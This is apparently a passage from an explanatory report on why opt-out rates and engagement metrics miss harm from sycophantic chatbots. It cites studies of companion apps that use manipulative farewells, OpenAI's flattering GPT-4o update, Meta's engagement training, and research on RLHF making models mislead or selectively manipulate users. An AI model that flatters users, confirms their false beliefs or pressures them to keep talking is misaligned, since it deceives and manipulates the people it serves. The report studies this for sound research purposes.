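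Ratings from everyday use point in the same direction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment" in conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

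The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

When a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings varied with the kind of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, still gave above-average ratings, but those who had done something they regretted, such as sending a former partner a message that Claude had drafted, gave ratings well below average.

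People seem to rate harmful conversations poorly when they discover the harm and favorably when they don't. Part of this contrast comes from the method, however, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice will rarely praise it. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give one, and each covers a whole conversation. They don't show whether the same users would have preferred a franker answer.

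### Staying without enjoying it

Some designs keep people talking without pleasing them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied apps that offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Across three sets of conversations, the share in which users said goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. A goodbye gives the chatbot a chance to respond before the user closes the app.

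To see how apps respond when users try to leave, the researchers had a language model play the user. In each of six popular apps, it held 200 conversations, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others pleaded, demanded an answer or described physically holding the user back. The sixth, a mental wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

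These apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they can profit from longer conversations. That does not prove anyone planned the replies. A chatbot that plays a devoted partner may become clingy because many lovers in its training text behave that way. But Flourish's record suggests that a company can avoid such replies if it wants to.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the same tactics on 1,161 people, who each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. The software then told them to send a farewell, after which they could leave or keep talking. A separate group of 1,137 people only read a farewell and the chatbot's reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Leaving aside small differences in wording, the two experiments can be set side by side:

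| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Extra time in chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
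| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic prolonged the conversation. The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, which must refer to the number of messages, since time spent rose about sixfold. Enjoyment explained none of the increases. The hint worked by making people curious, while the other tactics mostly provoked angry or polite replies. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

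Crude pressure could drive users away, and a company that relied on it might see more cancellations. But the hint prolonged conversations most and did not measurably increase the wish to leave for good, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The hint closely resembles the closing offers in the invented example near the start of this report. That chatbot's users would have no strong urge to switch the offers off, however much time they lost.

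The experiments lasted minutes, and a trick that works once may become tiresome with repetition. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by directly adjusting its internal calculations. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

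At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Yet those versions made people sadder about conversations ending and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of daily use did not detectably improve their mental or social wellbeing.

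Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. Such a person would look like a loyal customer in a company's records. Their study does not show that the chatbots harmed anyone, however, and there is some hope that people may stop using them as the appeal fades. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps do lose many users over time. But when someone gradually stops using an app after six months, there is no record of which design was at fault.

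### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People sometimes object to losing a model known for flattery. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Critics had called GPT-4o sycophantic, and OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update to it that April. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

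Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many writers also objected to losing the choice. The posts are a poor guide to what most users felt, because they came from only 381 accounts and people write public posts partly for effect.

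OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o for good two weeks later. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That could still be about 100,000 people if ChatGPT has 100 million daily users, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) assumes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Some of them tried to build their own copies.

The 0.1% figure also understates the model's popularity among people who could use it. Only paying subscribers could choose between models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o themselves, so the figure leaves out anyone who missed it but stayed with the default, much as opt-out rates leave out people who never find the switch.

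Choosing GPT-4o was a kind of opt-out, because users had to work around the newer model that ChatGPT offered by default. A company that treated every departure from its default as a sign of harmful design would have drawn the wrong conclusion here, since it could have kept these users by making the new model flatter them more.

It is less clear that they wanted flattery. OpenAI said that some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection, roughly 57,000 posts, by topic. The largest group, about 30%, concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. Others dealt with notice periods, the quality of the replacements and users' rights. A person could share most of these complaints without wanting a chatbot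 that always agrees.

OpenAI responded to the feedback by adding settings for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. These could also help people who find it too effusive, but they may not protect anyone's judgement. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people's views of a dispute just as much in neutral, machine-like replies as in warm, human-sounding ones. A chatbot with the warmth turned down may still tell users they did nothing wrong.

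### Users who notice

Some people recognise flattery and act on it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Users devised their own tests, such as giving ChatGPT a bad business idea to see whether it would object, asking the same question in two ways, or comparing its answers with those of rival chatbots. Some posed as a different person to see whether it would agree with that person too.

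After noticing the flattery, many users wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning. About 8% of the discussions dealt with such instructions. Others learned to skip the compliments or moved to another chatbot. Some stopped confiding in AI and used it only for practical tasks. One user had come to see the chatbot's apparent humanity as manipulation that lonely people gradually learn to accept.

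This study is the best evidence that users are not helpless. It shows that people without special training can detect sycophancy, resent it and change their habits. It can't show how many do, because the researchers searched for posts with words related to flattery, and people who never notice flattery don't write about it. The study's percentages also come from counting words, which is a rough way to measure opinion.

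People seem to notice manipulation much less often when they are busy with something else. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used several manipulative tactics. They could flag anything that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of it. Participants flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time, and followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77% of the cases where it used sycophancy.

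The researchers also tested a monitoring tool, an animated dog that warned people when it detected manipulation. The simplest version, which gave brief warnings during the conversation, reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, but did not make them significantly better at flagging manipulation themselves. People can apparently resist manipulation without being able to identify it, which is more encouraging for the design of warnings than for opt-outs.

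In a summary of the research on farewells, the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that people who perceived an intention to manipulate them were less likely to keep talking out of curiosity. Experienced users may therefore learn to ignore the "one more thing", though it would still work on newcomers.

### Four outcomes and what the company sees

A feature can harm or help a person, and that person can keep it or drop it. The earlier formula for the opt-out rate put everyone who had not noticed a loss into *e*, the share of informed users who find the switch worth the effort. It helps to count them separately. Let r be the share of harmed users who recognise the harm, so that *e* now covers only people who have recognised it:

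opt-out rate = n × r × a × e + (1 − n) × b

If everyone knows about the switch and can use it in a second, *a* and *e* are both 1, but a small *r* will still keep the opt-out rate low.

Suppose two companies each give 1,000 users a chatbot with a prominent off button. One chatbot is flattering. It harms 300 people, 5% of whom realise this and switch it off. Of the people it helps, 1% also switch it off. The other chatbot is blunt. It harms only 20 people, half of whom realise this and switch it off. Of the people it helps, 5% switch it off because they dislike hearing that they are wrong.

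| Outcome | Example | Flattering chatbot | Blunt chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and kept | A user believes a conspiracy theory that the chatbot confirmed, and gives it a thumbs-up | 285 | 10 |
| Harmful and dropped | A user notices the flattery and stops asking for personal advice | 15 | 10 |
| Useful and kept | A user restores Firefox's translation after blocking its other AI features | 693 | 931 |
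| Useful and dropped | A user abandons a chatbot that rightly told them to apologise | 7 | 49 |
| **Opt-out rate** | | **2.2%** | **5.9%** |

The blunt chatbot's opt-out rate is more than twice that of the flattering one, although the flattering one harms 15 times as many people. A company that compared only opt-out rates would choose the flattering chatbot.

The opt-out rate is most misleading about people who keep something harmful, because keeping it counts as being satisfied. Opt-outs by people who drop something useful also count as evidence against the product. In this example, 49 of the blunt chatbot's 59 opt-outs come from people it was helping.

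Real records would also miss many people who stop using something harmful, because most of the responses that Noshin and colleagues describe don't involve an off switch. A user who writes instructions against flattery appears in the company's data as someone who has customised the product. A user who stops asking about their marriage but still asks for recipes appears as an active user with shorter conversations. Someone who moves to a rival chatbot may look like a customer who found a lower price.

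The table also simplifies by treating each chatbot as either good or bad for a person. The same model may help someone fix a program and also discourage them from apologizing to a friend. Sharma and colleagues' figures suggest that this is common, since the risk is concentrated in personal conversations while software accounts for about 40% of Claude's use. An off switch for the whole product removes both, so many people would reasonably leave the product on for the programming help.

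### Whether it is paternalistic to call a liked product harmful

All of this depends on someone deciding that a product harms people who say they like it. Adults know their own lives better than a researcher does, and may resent being told they chose badly. One protester in Lai's study compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

The objection has little force against the research on farewells, because the standard there comes from the users themselves. They had said they were leaving, and most of the 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving. This is enough to show that the chatbot was working against them, without a theory of the good life.

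It is also fairly weak where people come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues avoid prescribing values to users by defining disempowerment in terms of whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgements and actions fit their own values. They don't treat asking for guidance as harmful in itself, and they accept that the high ratings could partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Some of the users who sent messages written by Claude later said themselves that "it wasn't me". But for the rest, an AI classifier judged the risk from a transcript, without anyone asking the person what they valued.

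The objection applies more strongly to Cheng and colleagues, whose measure treats willingness to repair a relationship as good, even though some relationships are not worth repairing. In the discussions that Noshin and colleagues collected, some people said ChatGPT's validation had helped them to recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis. Positive feelings about sycophancy and similar behaviour were about as common as negative ones, at 10% and 9% of discussions. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people to practise social skills. A colder model might harm these users.

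A researcher can call a product harmful, and a company can offer a less flattering setting, without taking the choice away from users. The charge of paternalism fits OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 better than it fits a study of how such models behave. Lai concludes that how a company makes such a change can matter as much as the change itself.

Bernheim and Rangel's test for poor choices sets aside a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood it. Someone going through a divorce may want comfort from a chatbot and know that it will take their side, so they understand what they are getting, while someone who calls the same chatbot "objective" has misunderstood it. Both might keep the chatbot for equally long and give it the same rating.

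Researchers could distinguish an informed preference for flattery from a mistaken one by using the Reddit users' method. After a person has received advice about a quarrel, the same model could answer the question again as if the other party had asked it. If the model takes the other party's side as well, the user will know that its support is weak evidence of who is right. People who still prefer the flattering version have made an informed choice, and it would take a much stronger argument to call them mistaken.

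## How training on user reactions and personalisation produce flattery

If a company trains its model on user ratings, thumbs-ups for flattering answers may make the next version flatter everyone a little more. A user who dislikes this and switches off a feature changes the product only for themselves.

Companies train chatbots in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains it on sample requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A company's metrics can shape the model's behaviour most directly through these scores.

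### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

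During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers on things such as whether they are correct and safe and whether users like them. For this update it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

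Training can favour flattery without anyone deciding to reward it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company scores each answer by adding its quality score to *w* times its thumbs score, where *w* is the weight given to users' ratings. A frank answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for thumbs, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.25, the frank answer wins by 0.925 to 0.825. If *w* is 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3. Training favours the flattering answer whenever *w* is above 0.5, despite its lower quality score.

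OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before its release. So did the A/B tests, which compare users given a new version with users who still have the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of the many candidate versions, called HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

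The A/B tests had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI judged the new version partly by users' thumbs ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve. If users rate flattering answers more highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then raises its ratings in the tests.

OpenAI says that some of the people who tested the model by hand felt it was slightly "off", but that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users who had tried it liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". Its launch process included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in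 2022.

Over the next two days, users complained publicly that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI says it was also watching early usage and feedback that weekend. Neither account mentions opt-outs as a way the company found the problem.

The public may have ridiculed a model that test users had liked because flattery is easier to recognise when people compare the responses they get. A person who hears that their idea is brilliant may believe it until they see screenshots of the same praise for a hundred other ideas. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and many others may have kept enjoying the compliments.

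When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March that was not neutral either. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the months of trouble they describe.

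The thumbs ratings are the most likely cause of the April failure, but the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, which could also have caused it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the cause, it would have to train the same model with and without the score based on those ratings.

### What OpenAI did with user signals next

OpenAI promised to test future models for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking.

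That October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Two months later Altman ordered staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT because of competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that his memo called for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users rather than professional evaluations. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now benefit from them. A person who worked on GPT-4o said that training on them had produced a "wow" bump in daily use.

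ziyunli's blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes more of this reporting. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of those choices, a method that it called "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. People were therefore returning more often to a model that was hardly any better at those tasks. It may have been better in other ways that users had good reason to value, such as clearer writing, which a science test would not measure.

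OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is probably right for someone who uses it to write software, but OpenAI had evidence that heavy use can accompany harm. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the use hurt them, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. But a company can't conclude from a rise in daily use alone that its users are doing well.

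### How Meta trained chatbots for engagement

OpenAI describes engagement as a sign of usefulness, but Meta made it the goal for the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain how Meta trained the models behind these characters, and define their goal as improving "user engagement breadth and depth".

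Breadth measures how regularly people use the chatbots. Meta calculates the share of periods in the test week in which each user used them, then averages these shares across users. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbots at least once.

Depth can rise when people opt out, because it is an average over only those who still use the chatbot. Suppose 50 people send ten messages a week and another 50 send two, so the average is six. If 25 of the light users switch the chatbot off, the average rises by 22%, to 7.3, although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason for Meta to report both.

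Neither measure says how to improve a particular reply, because each describes a group of people over a week. Meta therefore used a substitute that it could calculate for every reply, and repeated the following steps for each version:

1. Meta collected conversations with the current model, filtered them for safety and privacy, and selected a varied sample.
2. Paid annotators compared alternative replies to the same message and chose the more engaging one.
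3. Meta trained a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score, to predict the annotators' choices.
4. It trained the chatbot to write replies that would score higher.
5. It ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one.

The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two replies have scores r₁ and r₂, then:

probability that an annotator prefers the first = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

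Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

Meta went through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those eight raised engagement. The largest gains in a single test were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

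Version 12's failure shows what can go wrong when a company trains on a substitute. Meta checked each new version by counting how often the reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version. On conversations with real users, successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons, and version 12 won 70.7%. But on conversations with Meta's own testers it won only 43.7%, and in the A/B test engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to write replies that the reward model overrated, such as ones with far too many emojis. Meta now regards a win rate above 65% as a warning.

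The A/B test revealed this mistake because the new replies put people off. In April 2025, OpenAI's A/B tests favoured the faulty version because people liked the fault. A company that tests for engagement can detect replies that bore or irritate users, but it will count successful flattery as an improvement.

### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on users' reactions

Meta also trained models to predict how users would react to a reply. It considered using these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, but Nie and colleagues found four biases that made them unsuitable:

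- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it when the final answer arrives. A model trained on thumbs therefore learns to favour long answers over useful questions.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The pleasantries get credit for whatever satisfied the user earlier. Nie and colleagues connect this bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
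- The proportion of positive reactions varies with the activity, for instance between romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can predict reactions by recognising the activity, without judging the reply at all.
- The models paid too much attention to the user's earlier mood. If someone was already happy, a poor reply could still get a high score.

Meta kept two of the predictions, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, but reduced their role to helping choose the best of several replies as examples for fine-tuning.

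The signals Meta lists are a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" reaction, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. None of them records a user switching the chatbot off, hiding it or deleting a character. If a user leaves in disgust without giving feedback, the signals show only that they did not continue, as they would for a user who left for an unrelated reason.

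Flattery is also missing from the main response characteristics that Meta says it monitored, which included emojis, repetitive phrases, preachiness and needless refusals. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which Nie and colleagues describe as more "uplifting and supportive". The increase may reflect both kindness and flattery, which a measure of tone can't separate.

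Engagement training did give users some things they wanted. Characters broke their instructions in 26.6% of responses in version 2 but only 5.8% in version 8, so a character created as a gloomy pirate was much more likely to act like one. Part of the growth came from pictures, which later versions could send without being asked. People use these chatbots mainly for company and entertainment, so time spent is a better guide to their interests than it would be for a medical adviser. The earlier research on companion apps and emotional farewells shows that it is still an imperfect guide.

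### Impressing the user

An answer can get a good rating for being flattering, confident or just long, because people rate it when they read it, usually before they find out whether it was right.

Researchers had shown this in the laboratory before the GPT-4o update. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human approval (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024), models trained on simulated users could learn to manipulate the few who rewarded manipulation and behave normally with everyone else. An A/B test that reports only averages could easily miss this selective manipulation.

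Since then, researchers have worked out when training on preferences should make flattery worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a user who states a false belief. The model's possible answers either agree with the belief or correct it. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, the probability of each answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

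Here β measures how strongly the company optimises for reward. Suppose a model initially agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model gives one point to answers that agree and none to answers that correct the belief. With β = 1, the model agrees 40% of the time, and with β = 2, 65%. In this theory, optimisation amplifies a tendency the model already has, so a model that never agreed to begin with would not start.

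Whether training makes a model more sycophantic depends on whether agreement or correction gets the higher average reward. That depends on how strongly raters prefer each answer, as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 55% of raters choose the agreeing answer, but in the tenth, 95% choose the correction. The reward model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the share who prefer agreement divided by the share who prefer correction. This is 0.20 in each of the first nine comparisons and −2.94 in the last, so the average is −0.11. Correction therefore gets the higher average reward, and gentle optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

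To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added users' mistaken beliefs to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. For about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The reward models therefore favoured correction more often than flattery, but a chatbot that learned to flatter users on a third of the questions containing mistaken beliefs would still be a poor source of advice.

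The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of one point would bring the rate of agreement back to 20%. But the company would need to detect agreement reliably during training, and this is difficult because beliefs are often only implied and a model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

### Is preference training really to blame?

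In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question the usual explanation. They studied three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. They tested whether each copy abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, echoed a user's opinions, or validated people who described social or moral dilemmas.

The models were already sycophantic before preference training, the stage in which developers train a model on people's choices between answers. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's tendency to echo opinions, came from a later stage that rewards verifiably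 correct answers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame for chatbots' flattery than users' preferences are. That would weaken the defence that companies are only giving people what they ask for.

However, AI models already trained on human preferences wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and some of the flattery may have come from them. The three models also didn't go through anything like OpenAI's update, which trained a model already in use on the reactions of ChatGPT users. Yang and colleagues show that sycophancy can arise without preference training, but training heavily on user ratings may still make it worse.

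Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the preferences themselves. Most of these researchers work at Meta. They point out that agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying, so they built a grader that takes this into account. It matched the majority of human judges on 92% of the 299 examples in the first check. They then used it to compare the answers that people had chosen and rejected in three public datasets:

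| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was right. Cheng and colleagues found a much stronger preference for flattery when people asked about their own disputes.

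Who rates the answers may explain part of the difference. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who wrote a question are more likely to share the mistake in it, and so to reward an answer that repeats it. They predict that training on these people's ratings will produce more sycophancy than training on outsiders' ratings. There is a hint of this in the datasets. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't test the prediction. If the prediction is right, a thumbs-up in ChatGPT is especially risky to train on, because it nearly always comes from the person who asked the question.

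A company can also train a model to flatter users without collecting user ratings, by having another AI model grade its answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on instructions that emphasised 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions emphasised the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause problems. When they chose 20 values at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

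### When the model knows who is asking

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their largest effect in personalisation. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with something that it should question. Each message came from an invented person with a known background. They then gave the messages to 14 models, sometimes with a one-paragraph profile of that person or a long earlier conversation. The table shows how each addition changed the rate of inappropriate agreement:

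| What came before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| The person's profile, directly before | +6.97 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation fitting the same person | +3.53 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 points |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |

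The two controls at the bottom show that neither extra text alone nor a description of an arbitrary person makes models more agreeable. The profile had the largest effect when it fitted the person and came immediately before the message. Personal conversation also had an effect, though a smaller one, even when it came from a different person.

Every model became more sycophantic when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Claude 4.6 Opus received the same profiles as the other models, so a model can evidently have a good deal of information about someone without flattering them much more.

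According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Jain and colleagues (2026) had also found, in *Interaction context often increases sycophancy in LLMs*, that models agreed with users more when they could draw on earlier conversations or a memory profile. The newer study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checks whether the agreement was appropriate, and it separates the effect of a fitting profile from the effect of having any profile. OpenAI was more cautious in May 2025, when it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

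### What a user gains by switching memory off

These results suggest that a user who switches memory off can expect about a quarter less flattery. Without any profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with about 22% of the messages on average, and a matching profile directly before the message would raise that to about 29%. The other three-quarters of the inappropriate agreement comes from the model itself and would remain after the profile was removed.

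Switching memory off may reduce flattery less in everyday use than in the study. The study's messages were designed to elicit unwarranted agreement, whereas many real requests contain nothing to agree with. Real memories are also patchier than the study's profiles and may be less relevant to the question. And switching memory off doesn't erase what a person has said in the current chat, so someone who has spent an hour describing their marriage has still given the model personal details to work from.

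How people phrase a message may matter more than whether the model remembers them. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the message showed little openness to disagreement, and 14.0% of the time when it showed a lot. This 20-point gap is nearly three times the average effect of the profile. People who are least open to disagreement may therefore be both the most in need of correction and the least likely to get it.

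Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested single replies to invented users, from models that newer releases have since overtaken. They call the experiment a stress test, and it can't show how often memory misleads real users. To find out, a company would have to switch memory off for randomly chosen volunteers, compare the advice given with and without memory over several weeks, and check whether the volunteers noticed any difference.

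Nobody has yet tested how memory and training on ratings work together. If a chatbot uses a person's profile to agree with them and they give the answer a thumbs-up, the company may train the next model to use profiles this way more often. Users who had switched memory off would be less exposed to the result, but their conversations would also be missing from the data that taught the model how to use a profile.

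Switching off personalisation can backfire for some of the users most alert to flattery. Many of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study had written standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them. If a user turns off a setting that also covers those instructions, the chatbot will have less information about them, but it will also stop receiving their request to be challenged.

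## Whether opt-outs should be used to train models

Meta's user signals do not include whether a person switches the chatbot off. Training on approval can make a model more flattering, so an obvious remedy is to train on opt-outs as well. A company would adjust the model to give fewer answers like the ones people received before they opted out.

### Evidence that engagement data lack

Engagement data, which record what people did with a product, are a poor guide to what they disliked. *CoNRec* (2026) makes this point about recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show each person. Someone who gives no positive feedback is usually neutral, so a company can't learn what people dislike by reversing a model of what they like.

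Some recommender systems already learn from refusals. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, ran an A/B test of a system that used negative feedback, including when people only glanced at a video. According to *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023), the system beat a version without that feedback on every metric the company measured. But user questionnaires improved only slightly, with positive answers rising by about 1% and negative answers falling by less than 0.1%.

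An opt-out may be especially strong evidence of what users value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) tried to estimate whether Twitter users valued a notification, rather than merely reacted to it. The paper assumed that nobody who clicked "See less often" valued the notification, and used this to infer what other behaviour implied. Before taking any behaviour into account, the model gave a 50% chance that the user valued the notification. A click raised this to 65% and a reply to 93%, but switching off notifications lowered it to zero. The researchers checked that these results were plausible, but did not test whether training on them would leave users better off.

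### What a choice reveals

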